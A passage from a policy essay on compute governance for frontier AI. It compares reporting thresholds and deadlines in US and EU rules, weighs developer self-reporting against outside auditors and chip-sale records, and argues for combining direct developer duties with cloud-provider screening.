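The developer could also put 40,000 chips in each of three buildings, which would keep each site below the threshold in the 2023 order. If it bought the chips through three subsidiaries, the seller would have to trace the subsidiaries' ownership, much as a bank does, to find out that they were all buying for the same developer. A threshold on total training computation avoids the problem, because the run still uses 2 × 10^26 operations.

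Timing can matter as much as coverage. Under the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, companies would have had to list by 15 April any activities planned for the next six months. If the developer decided on 20 April to start training on 1 May, its next notice would not be due until 15 July, almost four weeks after the run finished. The developer would then have another 30 days to answer any questions officials sent.

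The EU's deadline is much better. The developer knows on 20 April that the run will exceed 10^25 operations, so if it intends to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission by 4 May. An American rule could copy this or require notice before a run starts. A cloud provider would have known about the run as soon as the developer reserved the chips.

### Can a developer report on itself?

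*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. This is a large part of its case for using cloud providers, which can give the government a second account of what a developer did.

Treating the developer as its own provider, or placing a duty directly on developers, leaves no separate company that could expose a hidden training run. A cloud provider and its customer would have to agree to hide a run, and either could later give the other away. Inside one company, the people who count the chips and the people who use them answer to the same chief executive, and both may benefit if a model comes out on time.

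The obvious reply is to use outside auditors, who could visit the sites, count the chips and read the logs of the software that assigns work to them. They could also check the developer's estimate of its training computation by comparing the results of the two methods in the European Commission's guidelines, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's design. The two results should roughly agree if the developer is honest and competent.

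For example, the 120,000 chips in the leased building could do about 3.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed. If the developer reports one training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, the auditor can ask how the remaining capacity of 3.2 × 10^26 was used. The chips may have been used for experiments or for answering customers' questions, or they may have been idle. The logs should support whichever answer the developer gives.

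An audit like this works only if the auditor knows about all the chips. A developer that wanted to hide a run would probably do it at an undeclared site, and an auditor could check every declared site without finding anything wrong. The chip seller's records would reveal the undeclared site, just as NetsUnion gave China's central bank a record of payments that was independent of Alipay.

Auditors have conflicts of interest too. Tuch's warning about accountants who depend on the clients they monitor applies more strongly to AI, because AI auditors have so few clients. An auditor that loses one frontier developer might lose a fifth of its business. Synapse hired a consultancy to reconcile its ledgers the year before it collapsed, so hiring an outside expert does not guarantee that anyone will fix the problem in time.

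It would help if the regulator chose the auditor and paid it from a levy on all developers. There would still be a shortage of people who can read training logs and don't want to work for developers, and developers would still fear that an auditor might pass their secrets to a rival. A 49-day training run could also start and finish between annual visits, so auditors would need continuous access, or at least logs that the developer cannot edit without being detected. These problems are serious, but they seem manageable when only a handful of companies need auditing.

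### Is cloud screening still worth having?

Defenders of cloud screening can argue that it still reaches developers who are unable to build their own data centres. Egan and Heim argue that AI needs so much computing power that most developers cannot practically run their own. Renting a 25-megawatt site for long enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations would cost a newcomer about $140 million, at recent prices of $16 million per megawatt per year. Buying the chips would make sense only if the newcomer had years of further work for them. This developer has to use an intermediary, like the small smuggler who cannot afford a lorry.

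Foreign customers are another reason to screen through cloud providers. An American law cannot easily impose a duty on a developer in another country, but it can require an American cloud provider to ask customers certain questions and to refuse service in certain cases. The cloud provider is also the only outside firm that can stop a training run after it has started.

Cloud screening could even become more valuable. If developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, more companies will be able to afford to train a model that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier, and many of them will rent the computing power from cloud providers. Regulators would then face many small, unfamiliar developers, which is much closer to the situation that made banks useful intermediaries.

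Critics' objection that screening burdens small users is fair against the January 2024 proposal, which set no compute threshold for identifying foreign customers, but weak against a rule with a high threshold. Fist notes that a provider can learn a lot from billing information alone, since a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not hosting a blog. Providers could leave everyone below the threshold alone, but they would then miss a customer who stays below it by splitting an order among several providers.

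Their other objection, that cloud screening misses the largest training runs, is correct, and no change to the cloud rules can fix it. Stricter screening could make the problem worse by giving developers another reason to leave the cloud. A direct duty on developers to report training runs, wherever they take place, removes that reason.

A government should therefore regulate frontier developers mainly through the direct duty. It would use sales records and auditors to check what those developers report, and cloud providers would screen everyone else above the threshold. A permanent duty on cluster owners would add fairly little. However, sales records would not include the millions of chips already in data centres, so the government would need a one-time declaration of existing clusters to know where those chips are. That declaration would become less important each year, as developers replaced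 those chips with new ones that the sellers had reported.
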